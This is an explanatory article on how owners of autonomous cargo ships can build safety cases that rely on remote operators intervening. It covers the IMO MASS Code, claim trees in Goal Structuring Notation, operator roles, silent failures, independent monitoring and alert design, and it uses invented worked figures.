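# Safety cases for autonomous ships that rely on human intervention

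## Autonomous ships, remote operations centres and safety cases

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines an autonomous ship, or maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), as one that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) limits the term to ships on which autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do. An autopilot or a highly automated engine room does not make a ship a MASS. Few ships sail without a crew today, though a growing number have completed successful trials, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

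Many of these ships depend on people ashore. A remote operations centre (ROC) is a site away from the ship where staff can operate some or all of its functions, and a remote operator is a qualified person who does so. Operators watch screens showing the ship's position, the traffic around it and the state of its machinery, respond to alerts, and send orders over a data link. They need situational awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the ship's surroundings and condition and anticipating what will happen next. The master may also work from the ROC if nobody is on board. IMO insists that a single human master be responsible for the ship at any moment, wherever that person is.

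An intervention is any action by a remote operator that changes what the ship would otherwise have done, from approving a new route to taking the controls. Some ships are safe only if operators intervene when needed, and their owners have to convince a regulator that these interventions will happen. One way to do that is to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

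### Who controls the ship

Under remote control, an operator ashore chooses the course and speed, and equipment on board carries out the orders. If the data link fails, nobody is steering the ship until an onboard system takes over. Under supervised autonomy, onboard software chooses the course and speed while an operator watches and can override it. Under unsupervised autonomy, the software does this without an operator watching, and people ashore may learn of a problem only from an alert or the coastguard.

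IMO treats each ship function separately, as autonomous or remotely operated, rather than sorting whole ships into these classes, and it lets the arrangement change between phases of a voyage. A ship might navigate autonomously offshore and switch to remote control in the harbour approach. The documents for each ship must therefore record who supervises each function and from where. The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships), distinguishes continuous, periodic and on-demand supervision. As Rajabally and Wylie report in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, the Bureau assumes in its risk categories that risk rises when supervision moves ashore and when it becomes less frequent.

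The MASS Code allows little unsupervised operation. It says that operators responsible for a ship should always be able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", with ample time and sufficient information to do so. An operator who checks the ship once an hour can hardly meet this standard unless a reliable alert calls them back early enough.

An invented example is a 90-metre ship that carries general cargo between ports in two countries at 12 knots, with no crew aboard. Its navigation system follows a route approved by the master and keeps clear of other traffic, and operators in a single ROC supervise it. All figures are illustrative. At 12 knots the ship covers about 370 metres a minute, roughly four times its length, so it travels one nautical mile if an operator takes five minutes to respond. Reliance on one ROC also exposes the ship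 to common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two or more safeguards. For example, a power cut in the building could disable the operator's screens, the spare workstation and the alarm panel.

### Inside and outside the safe limits

Each automated system on the ship has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. The example ship's cameras might detect small boats reliably only when visibility exceeds two nautical miles. IMO expects a system to be able to detect whether it is still within its domain.

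The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and cannot safely do, and under which conditions. These conditions are the sea area, its data coverage, traffic density, the weather, and how tasks are divided between people and systems. The example ship's envelope might allow coastal passages in winds of up to 15 metres per second with an operator on watch and at least one data link working. Because the division of tasks is part of the envelope, a ship can be outside its limits even in good weather if no operator is on watch in the ROC.

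Suppose the example ship runs into fog. The cameras are now outside their design domain, but radar still works and the ship remains within its envelope at reduced speed. IMO calls this a degraded state, a departure from normal operation or condition that could lead to something worse. If the radar then fails as well, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, so it enters a fallback state predefined for that situation. It might stop and hold its position clear of the shipping lane until an operator restores the radar or the fog lifts. If the ship cannot maintain the fallback state, a contingency plan applies.

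A ship is in an unsafe state when it is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state, or when it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. The example ship would be in an unsafe state if its position sensor drifted and it left the permitted channel at 12 knots while every display showed it on track. This would also be a silent failure, in which the ship leaves its safe limits without detecting or reporting it. Silent failures are especially problematic for a safety argument that relies on people ashore, because the operator receives no alert to intervene.

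The Code does not use these terms entirely consistently. Its chapter on system design describes continued operation "at a reduced performance level" as a fallback state, which sounds much more like the degraded state of the earlier chapters. Anyone writing a safety case would be wise to decide which meaning applies before claiming that the ship "falls back" safely.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

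At its smallest, a safety case has three parts. Here is one for the example ship, with invented figures:

- **Claim:** If the automatic steering fails, a remote operator can stop the ship before it runs aground.
- **Argument:** The alert leaves at least eight minutes in which an order to stop still prevents the grounding, and operators need at most four.
- **Evidence:** Stopping trials at sea, and simulator records of how long operators took.

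A claim is a statement that needs support from further claims or from evidence. The eight minutes are the time available, from the alert to the last moment when an intervention can still prevent harm. The four minutes are the time the operator needs to notice, understand, decide and get an effective order to the ship. The argument also credits the operator's action, which means that the action counts as a safeguard and the safety claim depends on it. If the operator actually needs ten minutes, the claim fails, however good the stopping trials were.

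Real safety cases contain hundreds of such steps, and prose hides the connections between them. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram. The usual form is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the definition, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has six main elements:

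| Element | Shape | Purpose | In the steering example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The operator can stop the ship before it grounds |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | Compare time available with time needed |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report of the stopping trials |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes what the claim means | Coastal route, 12 knots |
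| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | The data link carries the order |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or a strategy | The simulator has the same displays as the ROC |

Arrows with solid heads connect a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has yet to develop. The diagram makes gaps easier to see. The three-line version above omitted the data link, but the table lists it as an assumption, which a reviewer can question.

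SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. GSN is also not compulsory. *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, by Inge, Gardner and Brooking, describes an alternative called Claims, Argument and Evidence, which is similar at a basic level but has fewer elements for context, assumptions and justifications. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says there is no universally agreed format for the wider document either. It calls for authors to keep the case up to date as the system, its use or knowledge about it changes, and to look for evidence against their claims as well as for them.

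Critics have long complained about how safety cases are written. Inge and colleagues, who work on safety for the UK's naval programmes, say that consultants too often write the case after engineers have finished the product, with little access to the design or to the people who use it. They also repeat the criticism that authors are prone to confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe tends to assume that it is. Both problems could easily affect a claim about remote operators, because the shipbuilder may know little about how a control room runs on a quiet night.

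### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases grew out of British practice in industries where one accident can kill many people. The Windscale fire of 1957, in which a plutonium production reactor burned, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required a licence to install or operate a nuclear installation, with certain exceptions. The utility prepared the safety case, and the inspectorate reviewed it against general principles without publishing detailed rules. Today's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still assesses safety cases, and its guide for inspectors includes an appendix on structures of claims, arguments and evidence.

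The approach spread offshore after an accident on 6 July 1988 destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his report made 106 recommendations. In November 1990 the government told Parliament that it accepted his central conclusion that the operator should keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator should keep under review (Hansard, 1990). According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators had to submit their safety cases to HSE for acceptance.

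Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the move, then under way, away from a single set of rigid regulations that inspectors enforced on every installation. Operators now had to identify the hazards on their own platforms and demonstrate that they could operate safely.

Ship approval has traditionally been more like the older offshore system. Much of the technical detail around the main treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), is prescriptive. For example, the committee report that contains the MASS Code also sets out a test in which the launching ramps of free-fall lifeboats should withstand a static load of 2.2 times the working load. A surveyor can check this quickly, and the shipowner does not have to justify the figure.

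Rules like this work well for equipment that engineers have understood for decades, but badly for a remote operator. The existing conventions presuppose people on board, and Rajabally and Wylie point out that they were written for humans to read and carry out, so applying them to autonomous systems takes some interpretation. No table gives the number of minutes an operator ashore needs to understand a steering failure. The owner therefore has to make an argument for the particular ship, route and control room, and the regulator has to judge it.

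### The MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13–22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS chapter I, and to the remote operations centres that operate them, where the flag State (the country of registration) considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. The Code is non-mandatory, but IMO plans a binding version that would enter into force in 2032. In the meantime, SOLAS and the collision regulations bind the ships the Code covers.

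The Code's standard is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". IMO gives no accident rate for this level. The submitter (the company or other entity seeking approval) develops the evaluation criteria from the Code's own requirements and a risk assessment, and agrees them with the flag State. Rajabally and Wylie compare equivalence to human operation with the usual British engineering test, which requires owners to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They consider equivalence potentially more ambiguous and harder to demonstrate, and also less demanding. An owner could stop improving the ship once it matched a crewed one, even if further improvement were cheap.

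It is also unclear how safe a conventional ship is, because accident data leave out the collisions that an alert officer prevented. Rajabally and Wylie cite European accident data for 2014–2021 in which the human element influenced 81.1% of all contributing factors, but this figure does not show that a ship without a crew would be much safer. They also warn that replacing people with technology may introduce new and poorly understood causes of accidents. The standard that a remote operator has to match includes an officer on the bridge who can look out of the window and reach the controls in seconds.

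The Code does not appear to use the term "safety case", but it requires most of what a safety case contains. The base document is the concept of operations (ConOps), which describes the ship, its operation and the division of work between people and systems. The submitter must add a risk assessment and a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, with enough detail to evaluate the operators' workload. A regulatory gap analysis lists each departure from existing rules and explains why the alternative is equivalent. The Code also requires a plan for verification (testing that the systems meet their technical requirements) and validation (testing that they work safely in real operation), followed by the test reports. Before final approval, annex 1 calls for "a summary of the equivalence justifications" and the submitter's statement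 that the ship complies with the requirements set for its approval.

Together, these documents come close to a safety case, but in separate pieces. The top claim is that the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, the test reports are the evidence, and the summary is the natural place for the argument. The final certificate states that the ship's autonomous and remotely operated functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". However, the Code does not explicitly require the pieces to be connected for any one intervention. On the example ship, the task summary could assign the emergency stop to the operator, the risk assessment could count it as a safeguard, and a test report could show that the stop order works. The flag State might still find no single place where it could follow the reasoning from the steering failure, through the alert and the operator's decision, to the ship stopping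 in time. The submitter and the flag State can choose to write that argument down as a safety case, because the Code lets them agree on the format of the risk assessment and add other documents.

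## How a safety argument is built around a remote operator

Suppose the owner of the example ship wants to write a document explaining why the flag State can rely on an operator ashore. The argument depends on the operator's role. An operator who steers the ship through a harbour needs a steady link and a good view, while one who waits for alerts needs to receive them early enough to act on them.

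### Controller, responder and backstop

Operators ashore can have three roles. The names used for them below are informal and do not come from the MASS Code.

A controller routinely steers the ship or runs its machinery. On the example ship, this happens during the harbour approach, where the operator sets every course and speed. The controller is already paying attention, so the argument does not depend on an alert. It needs evidence that the displays show enough to steer by, that the data link lasts the whole approach, and that operators can stay attentive until the end of a watch. IMO wants the link to keep its full capacity after any single failure, and wants watchkeeping tasks that help people stay attentive. Evidence about controllers builds up quickly because every port call adds more remote steering. However, an interruption immediately leaves the ship with nobody steering it, and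 at 6 knots it moves about 185 metres in a minute.

A responder deals with situations that the ship's systems have identified. The navigation system might propose a route around a fishing fleet, which the master must approve before the ship can use it, or report a failed camera. The safety argument for this role depends on the ship detecting when it is close to its limits. The operator may have been looking at something else, so the owner also needs evidence of how long people take to understand the situation from scratch, and of what the ship does in the meantime.

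A backstop catches problems that the designers did not foresee and that the ship does not report. For example, the ship might be following its route exactly while a dredger works across the channel ahead, in a place where the software has learned to dismiss radar echoes as clutter, so no alert sounds. The operator has to notice the dredger, conclude that the navigation system is wrong and override it. This is by far the hardest role to support with evidence, because nobody can list the situations in advance. Simulator tests can show whether operators notice the surprises that test designers thought of, but that is only weak evidence that they would notice others.

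One operator may perform all of these roles in a single watch. If the safety case says only that "the operator monitors the ship", the flag State cannot tell which role the owner is relying on, and evidence for one role may do little to support another. Five hundred smooth harbour approaches, for example, do not show that an operator will respond well to an alert offshore at three in the morning.

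### Five claims behind one intervention

The owner's main claim is that human intervention prevents harm when the ship cannot prevent it alone. For the steering failure used earlier, this claim breaks down into five smaller ones. All figures are invented.

| Claim | On the example ship | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone recognises the need | The ship detects the steering failure, and an alert reaches the operator on watch within 15 seconds | Tests that disable each part of the steering in turn; records of alerts arriving at the ROC; a list of faults that produce no alert |
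| 2. There is time | An order to stop still works eight minutes after the alert, and operators need at most four | Distances to shallow water; stopping trials; timed simulator sessions |
| 3. The operator acts correctly | The operator orders a stop instead of repeatedly restarting the autopilot | Simulator sessions with the ROC's own staff, some unannounced and at night; training records; a study of workload |
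| 4. The order takes effect | The order reaches the ship, bypasses the failed system and stops the ship | Link measurements along the route; sea trials with one link switched off; override tests with the navigation computer frozen |
| 5. The ship is safe if any of these fails | If no order arrives within six minutes, the ship stops and anchors by itself | Sea trials in which nobody answers; proof that the automatic stop works without the steering, the ROC or the link |

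In Goal Structuring Notation, each row would be a goal beneath the main claim. If the ship sailed closer to the shore, the evidence for the second claim would no longer apply.

The intervention succeeds only if all of the first four claims hold. Suppose that each holds in 95% of the steering failures in which the earlier ones have held. All four then hold in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of steering failures, and the intervention fails in the other 19%. If the automatic stop works in 90% of those cases, the ship runs aground in about 2% of steering failures.

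That result depends on the automatic stop working as well after a failed intervention as in an ordinary test. If whatever made the intervention fail also disabled the automatic stop half the time, the figure would rise to about 9%. IMO therefore asks for mainly independent safeguards and a risk assessment that considers events affecting several systems at once. After a power cut at the ROC, only the fifth claim would still hold, so the automatic stop must not depend on anything in the building.

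The fifth claim also determines how much the safety argument depends on the operator. If the ship dependably stops itself after six minutes, the owner could leave the operator out of the argument for this failure and treat a prompt intervention as a way to avoid delay. If there is no room to stop or anchor, the argument depends mostly on the operator. Where the owner has a choice, relying on the automatic stop is usually better, because engineers can test a machine many times under the same conditions.

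The claims need to be tested together as well as separately. A simulator session that begins with one alert on the screen does not test how an operator copes when the same alert arrives among twenty others. IMO wants remote operators to take an active part in validation, in real-case scenarios, before the ship receives its certificates. For the steering failure, a good trial would run from the disabled rudder to the stopped ship, with the usual staff at the usual desks.

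### Hazards that the ship cannot signal

The BOAUT (Boundaries of Autonomy) project tried to work out such a safety argument for a real type of control room. KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm carried it out with Carmenta, RISE, Vindö marin and Undheim systems. Lloyd's Register and the University of York paid for it, according to KTH's *BOAUT*. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes the challenge as establishing whether autonomous ships with an onshore monitoring centre can be assured to operate as safely as manned ships.

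KTH originally planned to explore how an operator's wider view of the situation could help detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act. This is largely the backstop role. An operator with a view of the whole sea area might notice that a ship is heading into danger before the ship's own systems detect anything.

The project's final argument, from 2022, was narrower and left out hazards that the ship cannot signal. This moved the argument away from treating the operator as a backstop and towards treating the operator as a responder. The team presented the argument as a safety-case diagram, and its work included ten scenarios, as well as trials with eight practitioners.

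Drawing the line there is reasonable because when a ship raises an alert, engineers can test the alert, time the response and check the order. In a silent failure, the ship provides no support for the first claim in the table. The operator would have to spot the error by comparing the ship's data with an independent source, such as shore radar, and keep doing so through months in which nothing was wrong. Silent failures remain hazards even if the argument excludes them, so an owner who adopted the BOAUT structure would need a separate argument for them, and could not present the operator's general watchfulness as if the project had tested it.

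Trials with eight people are also too small to establish a low failure rate. If the true failure rate were 31%, all eight operators would handle a scenario correctly about one time in twenty. Such trials can still reveal a confusing display or missing information, and practitioners are more likely than students to notice that a procedure would never work at sea.

### Responsibility and blame

The BOAUT argument also included a claim about not blaming operators who had no meaningful control. This claim matters for safety as well as for courts and employers. An owner who credits the operator with stopping the ship is claiming that the operator can stop it. If the ship then runs aground, investigators will ask why the operator did not stop it. If the alert arrived with one minute left, the second claim in the table was false, and dismissing the operator would leave the next watch with the same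 problem. Operators who expect blame also have a reason not to report near misses, which are some of the best evidence the owner could have about the third claim.

The claim concerns only people without meaningful control, so it need not excuse carelessness. An operator who ignored a clear alert for eight minutes, with a working link and nothing else to do, had plenty of control. Investigators need good records to tell these cases apart. IMO calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote operation and automated decisions, and for the ship's systems to keep them for at least 30 days. With such logs, investigators could go through the claims in turn and check whether the alert arrived, whether the operator had time to act, what the screen showed and whether an order would have worked.

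Under IMO's MASS Code, owners may not give remote operators any task that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the ROC. An owner could cite this provision to support the claim about blame. If the safety case shows that nobody ashore could respond to a particular failure in time, the response should not be an operator's duty.

*Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (Twomey, 2025) draws on earlier research that describes three gaps in the use of autonomous systems, in shipping and elsewhere. The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what it does. The responsibility gap is uncertainty about who is morally responsible, and the liability gap is uncertainty about who is legally liable. All three could arise at once if software on the example ship turned it towards another vessel and the master ashore had ten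 seconds to react. Twomey proposes allocating responsibilities early among the organisations involved and checking that allocation throughout the system's life.

### Planned takeovers and unplanned ones

Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) at the University of York describe a more general method in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. It covers how to build a safety case for any system that makes decisions without direct human control. The process has eight stages and includes argument templates in Goal Structuring Notation that developers adapt to their own system.

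The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues divide this into a claim about the conditions in which the system is meant to operate autonomously and one about everything outside those conditions. To support the first claim, the developer identifies hazardous scenarios and writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control them. The developer then turns these requirements into more detailed ones at each level of the design. On the example ship, the requirement to report a steering failure would become separate requirements for the rudder sensor, the alert software and the radio. At each level, the developer either provides evidence that the design meets a requirement or breaks it down further.

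The claim about operation outside those conditions covers both a human operator taking control as planned and the system unexpectedly exceeding its limits. When the example ship reaches the harbour, the operator expects the handover and has read the traffic report, but a radar failure in fog forces a handover without warning. An owner who uses the template would be wise to argue these cases separately, because smooth planned handovers are poor evidence that sudden ones will go well.

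SACE has a stage for operation outside the intended conditions. Its activities include assuring that the system recognises the boundary of those conditions, assuring the transitions across it, and defining a minimum-risk strategy for operating outside it. These activities match the first and fifth claims in the table quite well. The top-level template has no separate claims about how much time a human operator has or whether the operator decides correctly, so a shipowner would have to add them.

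Hawkins and colleagues also mark points in the diagram where the developer must justify confidence in something the argument assumes, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. This is useful for remote operation because the claims about the steering failure could all be true even if the owner has overlooked the possibility of a faulty rudder indicator, which shows the rudder amidships when it is hard over. The safety case should therefore explain how the owner listed the situations that need an operator, and who looked for missing ones.

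The method has limits that matter for an ROC. It covers only work done before the system enters service and concentrates on one autonomous system at a time. It leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance, so it has no equivalent of BOAUT's claim about blame. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe" and that the developer has a working system safety process. Twomey doubts the second assumption holds in shipping, where he finds such processes fragmented or absent.

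### The control room as part of the argument

Twomey thinks research on autonomous ships has concentrated too much on the ship. His PhD thesis treats the ship, the ROC, the communications and the supporting services as one system, which he calls the maritime autonomous infrastructure. He argues that a ship loses a layer of protection when its owner removes the trained crew. A person on board can smell smoke or walk to the steering gear and work it by hand. A remote operator replaces some of this protection, but can notice only what sensors detect and do only what equipment can carry out.

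Twomey adapts the idea of layers of protection from the nuclear industry, where independent barriers prevent a fault from becoming an accident. He proposes five layers:

1. Prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Detect and control departures that still occur.
3. Activate engineered safety features.
4. Limit the consequences and prevent escalation.
5. Call on emergency services and other outside help.

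A remote operator could contribute to several of these layers, such as by correcting a small deviation in the second or taking emergency action in the fourth. But the owner should not count the same person at the same desk as two independent barriers, because whatever stopped the operator from noticing the deviation might well prevent the emergency action too.

One of Twomey's four case studies, a fire in the ROC, shows why the safety argument should cover the building. On a crewed ship, people respond to a fire alarm themselves and stay on board unless the master orders them to leave. Twomey points out that company procedures ashore will probably require everyone to evacuate the building until the emergency services let them back in. A false alarm caused by burnt toast could leave the example ship without an operator for an hour, in which it would travel 12 nautical miles. The third claim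 would then be false even if every system on board were working.

He also warns against assuming that a backup exists because staff believe it does. When Heathrow Airport closed on 21 March 2025, employees had believed its power supply was resilient because it had three separate connections to the national grid. Yet an overheated server room cut off remote access to some systems. For the example ship, the owner would have to trace what the spare workstation and the second data link depend on.

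Twomey considered using bow-tie diagrams, which show the threats that could lead to an accident on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers between them. He found them good for discussion but unsuitable as the main evidence, because control, jurisdiction and sailing conditions can change within one voyage. Each diagram describes a fixed situation, so analysts would have to redraw and recheck it after each change. A claim tree has much the same weakness, since the eight minutes in the table hold only for one stretch of coast. The owner could address this by keeping the tree's structure and replacing the evidence for each phase of the voyage. Simulator sessions might support the third claim on every coastal leg, but the owner would need to recalculate the time available for each one.

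Twomey had outside experts review his models, and he wants independent assessors with no financial interest in a project to examine its safety evidence. Such assessors would help counter the confirmation bias that critics see in safety cases. But expert review and case studies mainly test whether a method is complete and usable, so an owner cannot learn from them how often the operator will stop the ship in time.

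### Always able and prepared

Three paragraphs of IMO's MASS Code (II/8.7.1 to 8.7.3) set the standard for the people a safety argument relies on. Remote operators should be able to interpret the information the system gives them, supervise the system and check its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. They should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. The master should have the means to intervene when necessary.

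No owner could meet this standard if it were taken literally. Operators cannot take over while the link is down or while they are standing outside during a fire alarm, and no one can hand over control of a moving ship without any risk. IMO clearly expects interruptions, because the Code also requires measures for a lost connection, including a fallback state where necessary. The Code's wording on speed also varies. Operators should have "ample time" to take responsibility, the override for navigation should work immediately, and the software should allow a takeover in a time frame that minimises risk. These provisions are compatible only if the equipment must respond immediately and the person must have ample time.

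A more workable reading takes "always" to mean whenever the ship is inside its operational envelope. If nobody is able to take over, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a fallback state. The owner then has to show that an operator is ready whenever the ship is inside the envelope, and that the ship detects when no operator is ready. Owners can easily overlook the second requirement. The example ship can measure whether the link is working, but it cannot directly detect whether the operator is awake. Requiring the operator to press a button every few minutes would help, although someone can press a button without understanding the traffic.

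Showing that an operator is able to take over requires different evidence from showing that they are prepared to. An operator is able to take over if they have the necessary qualifications, authority, displays and controls, all of which an inspector can check during a routine visit. Whether the operator is prepared at a given moment depends on what they know about the ship at the time. Unannounced exercises are much better evidence of this than tests announced in advance.

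The provision on the master does not specify how many ships one master may command. An ROC that operates several ships needs a safe manning document for each and a joint watchkeeping plan approved by the flag States concerned. IMO gives adding a second ship to an ROC as an example of a change that may require review of the original approval. The owner of the example ship measured the four-minute response when the operator had nothing else to supervise. If a simultaneous alert from another ship raised the response time to seven minutes, only one minute of margin would remain.

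### The hardest cases

Thieme, Johnsen and Myklebust write in *Safety and Human Dependability in Seaborne Autonomous Vessels* that human safety supervisors need to handle the vessel in emergencies, with support from fallbacks, procedures and technology. The risk is that the safety case then assumes the operator can handle exactly the situations that were too hard for the automation.

Invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a skilled operator at the controls would handle 98 out of 100 encounters with other traffic. The software handles 95 of the 100 by itself and hands over the other five. If those five include the two that the operator would fail to handle, the operator succeeds in only three out of five handovers, or 60%. Simulator sessions with the full range of encounters would still give a success rate of 98%, and an owner who put that number in the safety case would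 greatly overstate how often the operator succeeds after a handover.

The objection is weaker where people and software have difficulty with different situations. A program might fail to classify a cluster of small radar echoes that an experienced officer quickly recognises as a sailing race. But operators often depend on the same sensors as the software. Twomey mentions salt, spray and ice on camera lenses, and waves that hide other vessels, as problems for image analysis at sea. An operator relying on the same camera has the same obscured view. So the owner needs to know which situations cause the ship to hand over control, and should base the simulator sessions on them instead of on ordinary traffic.

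One approach is to allow autonomy only in conditions where the ship can operate safely without help for longer than an operator takes to respond. The example ship might sail autonomously only when its systems can predict at least ten minutes of safe operation. When the prediction drops below ten minutes, the ship alerts the operator, and one who needs four minutes to respond can take over before the situation becomes an emergency. Slowing from 12 knots to 6 in fog would double the time before the ship reaches a fixed hazard. Under this limit, the operator receives more easy cases and fewer desperate ones, and the owner can test the response time beforehand.

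This seems the most convincing answer for an operator in the responder role, but it will mean more alerts and slower passages. In narrow waters the ship may never have ten minutes to spare, so it would need continuous remote control or people on board. The approach also depends on how well the ship predicts its own limits. If the power fails suddenly, or the position sensor drifts without an alert, the operator may not get ten minutes. The ship therefore has to be able to stop safely by itself, because the owner cannot simply assume that the operator will notice the problem. Where the ship has no room to stop safely, the owner should consider a standby tug or a different route.

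## Alerts, data links and override

An intervention depends on a chain of equipment as well as on the operator. Each step in the chain needs its own claim in the safety case.

| Step | What the safety case must claim | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The ship recognises that it is near or outside its limits | A sensor gives a plausible but wrong reading |
| Alert | The operator on watch gets a clear alert in time | The alert disappears among twenty others |
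| Data to the ROC | The operator sees the ship's current condition | The video freezes and nobody notices |
| Order to the ship | Genuine orders arrive promptly and the ship rejects false ones | The link drops, or an intruder sends the order |
| Response | The ship obeys even if its navigation computer has failed | The override runs through the failed computer |

### How a ship checks its own limits

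A system checks that it is within its operational design domain by comparing readings with limits. Some comparisons are simple, such as checking that the wind speed measured by a gauge is below 15 metres per second. Others are almost as hard as navigation itself. For example, if the cameras can cope with only a few small boats at a time, the ship has to detect the boats before it can count them.

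Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, describe the same difficulty for road vehicles, where checking the domain requires a perception system that can distinguish a wide range of conditions. They tested whether general-purpose AI models that process images and text could do this, using 2,320 pictures of 232 road features, weather conditions and other elements. Their classification test measured how often a model recognised the condition in the picture, but not how often it reported conditions that were absent, and the pictures showed mainly daytime scenes. A shipowner would need both rates, for night as well as day.

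### Silent failures

A check that relies on the ship's own perception can miss the errors that matter most. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning (2025)* includes instructions for software that monitors an autonomous cargo boat and looks for points along its path where it is likely to fail. The monitor receives a list of objects detected by the boat's perception software. If that software misses a kayak, the kayak is not on the list and the monitor has no basis for an alert about it.

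A monitor with its own sensors would avoid this problem, but it would still need a complete list of limits. Cheng et al. (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* that developers of neural-network perception software often specify the design domain only partly and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected. The example ship's written limits might cover visibility, wind and traffic but not glare from a low winter sun. Every reading could then be within limits while glare kept the cameras from detecting a fishing boat. Perception software also makes occasional mistakes in conditions it can normally handle, and checking the conditions will not detect those mistakes.

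A monitor may take some time to catch an error. Cheng et al. call the delay between a perception error and its detection crucial, because a car keeps moving towards an obstacle until the monitor reacts. A ship has the same problem on a longer timescale. If the example ship's software needs two minutes of inconsistent readings to detect that a position sensor has drifted, the ship travels about 740 metres before the alert sounds.

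The owner should feed plausible but false readings into each sensor as well as disabling equipment, because disabling equipment does not show how the ship responds to such readings. If a false reading raises no alert, the owner needs either an independent way to detect it or a reason why the ship stays safe if it goes undetected.

### Independent monitoring

A second sensor chain can make some silent failures trigger ordinary alerts. The example ship could compare its satellite position with the radar distance to a lighthouse, and the depth under its keel with the chart. If either pair disagrees, something is wrong, even if each reading looks normal by itself.

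*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems (2020)* develops this idea into a mathematical method for finding faulty parts of a perception system while it runs. The method also gives an upper limit on how many faulty parts it can detect. A ship's position sources show why such a limit exists. If two sources disagree, there is a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. A third source can identify the wrong one, unless two of the three are wrong in the same way. For example, if someone interfered with the satellite signals, two satellite receivers would both give a false position, even if they came from different manufacturers, and a majority vote would then reject the correct radar position.

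Another approach is to run different kinds of monitor side by side. *Connected Dependability Cage (2026)* proposes two monitors for automated road vehicles, one for the system's function and one for anomalies. It focuses on surroundings that the perception software did not encounter in training. When the monitors detect a risk, the system can be reconfigured or put into a reduced mode of operation.

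Under IMO's Code, the system that tracks the ship's stability should allow continuous supervision by an independent function or a person able to detect degraded performance. The chapter on navigation has no matching provision, although a navigation error that raises no alert seems at least as dangerous. The flag State could still ask for independent supervision of navigation as part of the risk assessment.

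Monitoring from shore is more independent because it shares no sensors with the ship. Vessel traffic services (VTS) monitor shipping in busy waters and port approaches and give ships information or instructions. A VTS radar would show the example ship outside the channel even if every screen in the ROC showed it on track. However, VTS operators often also see the position each ship broadcasts, which is wrong if the ship's sensor has drifted. A gap between the radar echo and the broadcast position would reveal the error, but a display that merges the two may hide that gap. Shore radar also covers limited areas and cannot show whether the ship has detected a kayak.

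IMO classes VTS as a third party not involved in operating the ship. An owner who wants to credit VTS as a safeguard therefore needs an agreement with it specifying who watches the ship, how large a deviation prompts a call and whom to call. Without one, VTS staff might reasonably assume that an odd course is intentional.

Shore radar can still share some of the ship's blind spots. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship's own check misses 5% of dangerous errors and shore radar misses 10% of those. Then 0.5% of dangerous errors escape both checks. But suppose a fifth of the errors the ship misses involve small wooden boats that the radar cannot detect either. If the radar still misses 10% of the others, about 1.4% escape both checks, almost three times as many.

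### Alerts

When the ship detects a problem, it has to alert someone ashore. Chapter 13 of the MASS Code builds on the principles for bridge alerts. Situations that should raise an alert include a critical system that is about to exceed its design domain, a loss of redundancy, entry into a fallback state and, most urgently, failure to enter one. Faults in the ROC itself, such as a power failure or a crashed workstation, should also raise an alert.

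A single fault can set off many alerts. If a hydraulic pump fails, the pump, the rudder, the autopilot and the route monitor might all trigger alerts within seconds. IMO therefore asks for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. An alert that reads "Steering lost: stop within eight minutes" would be far more useful than four separate fault codes.

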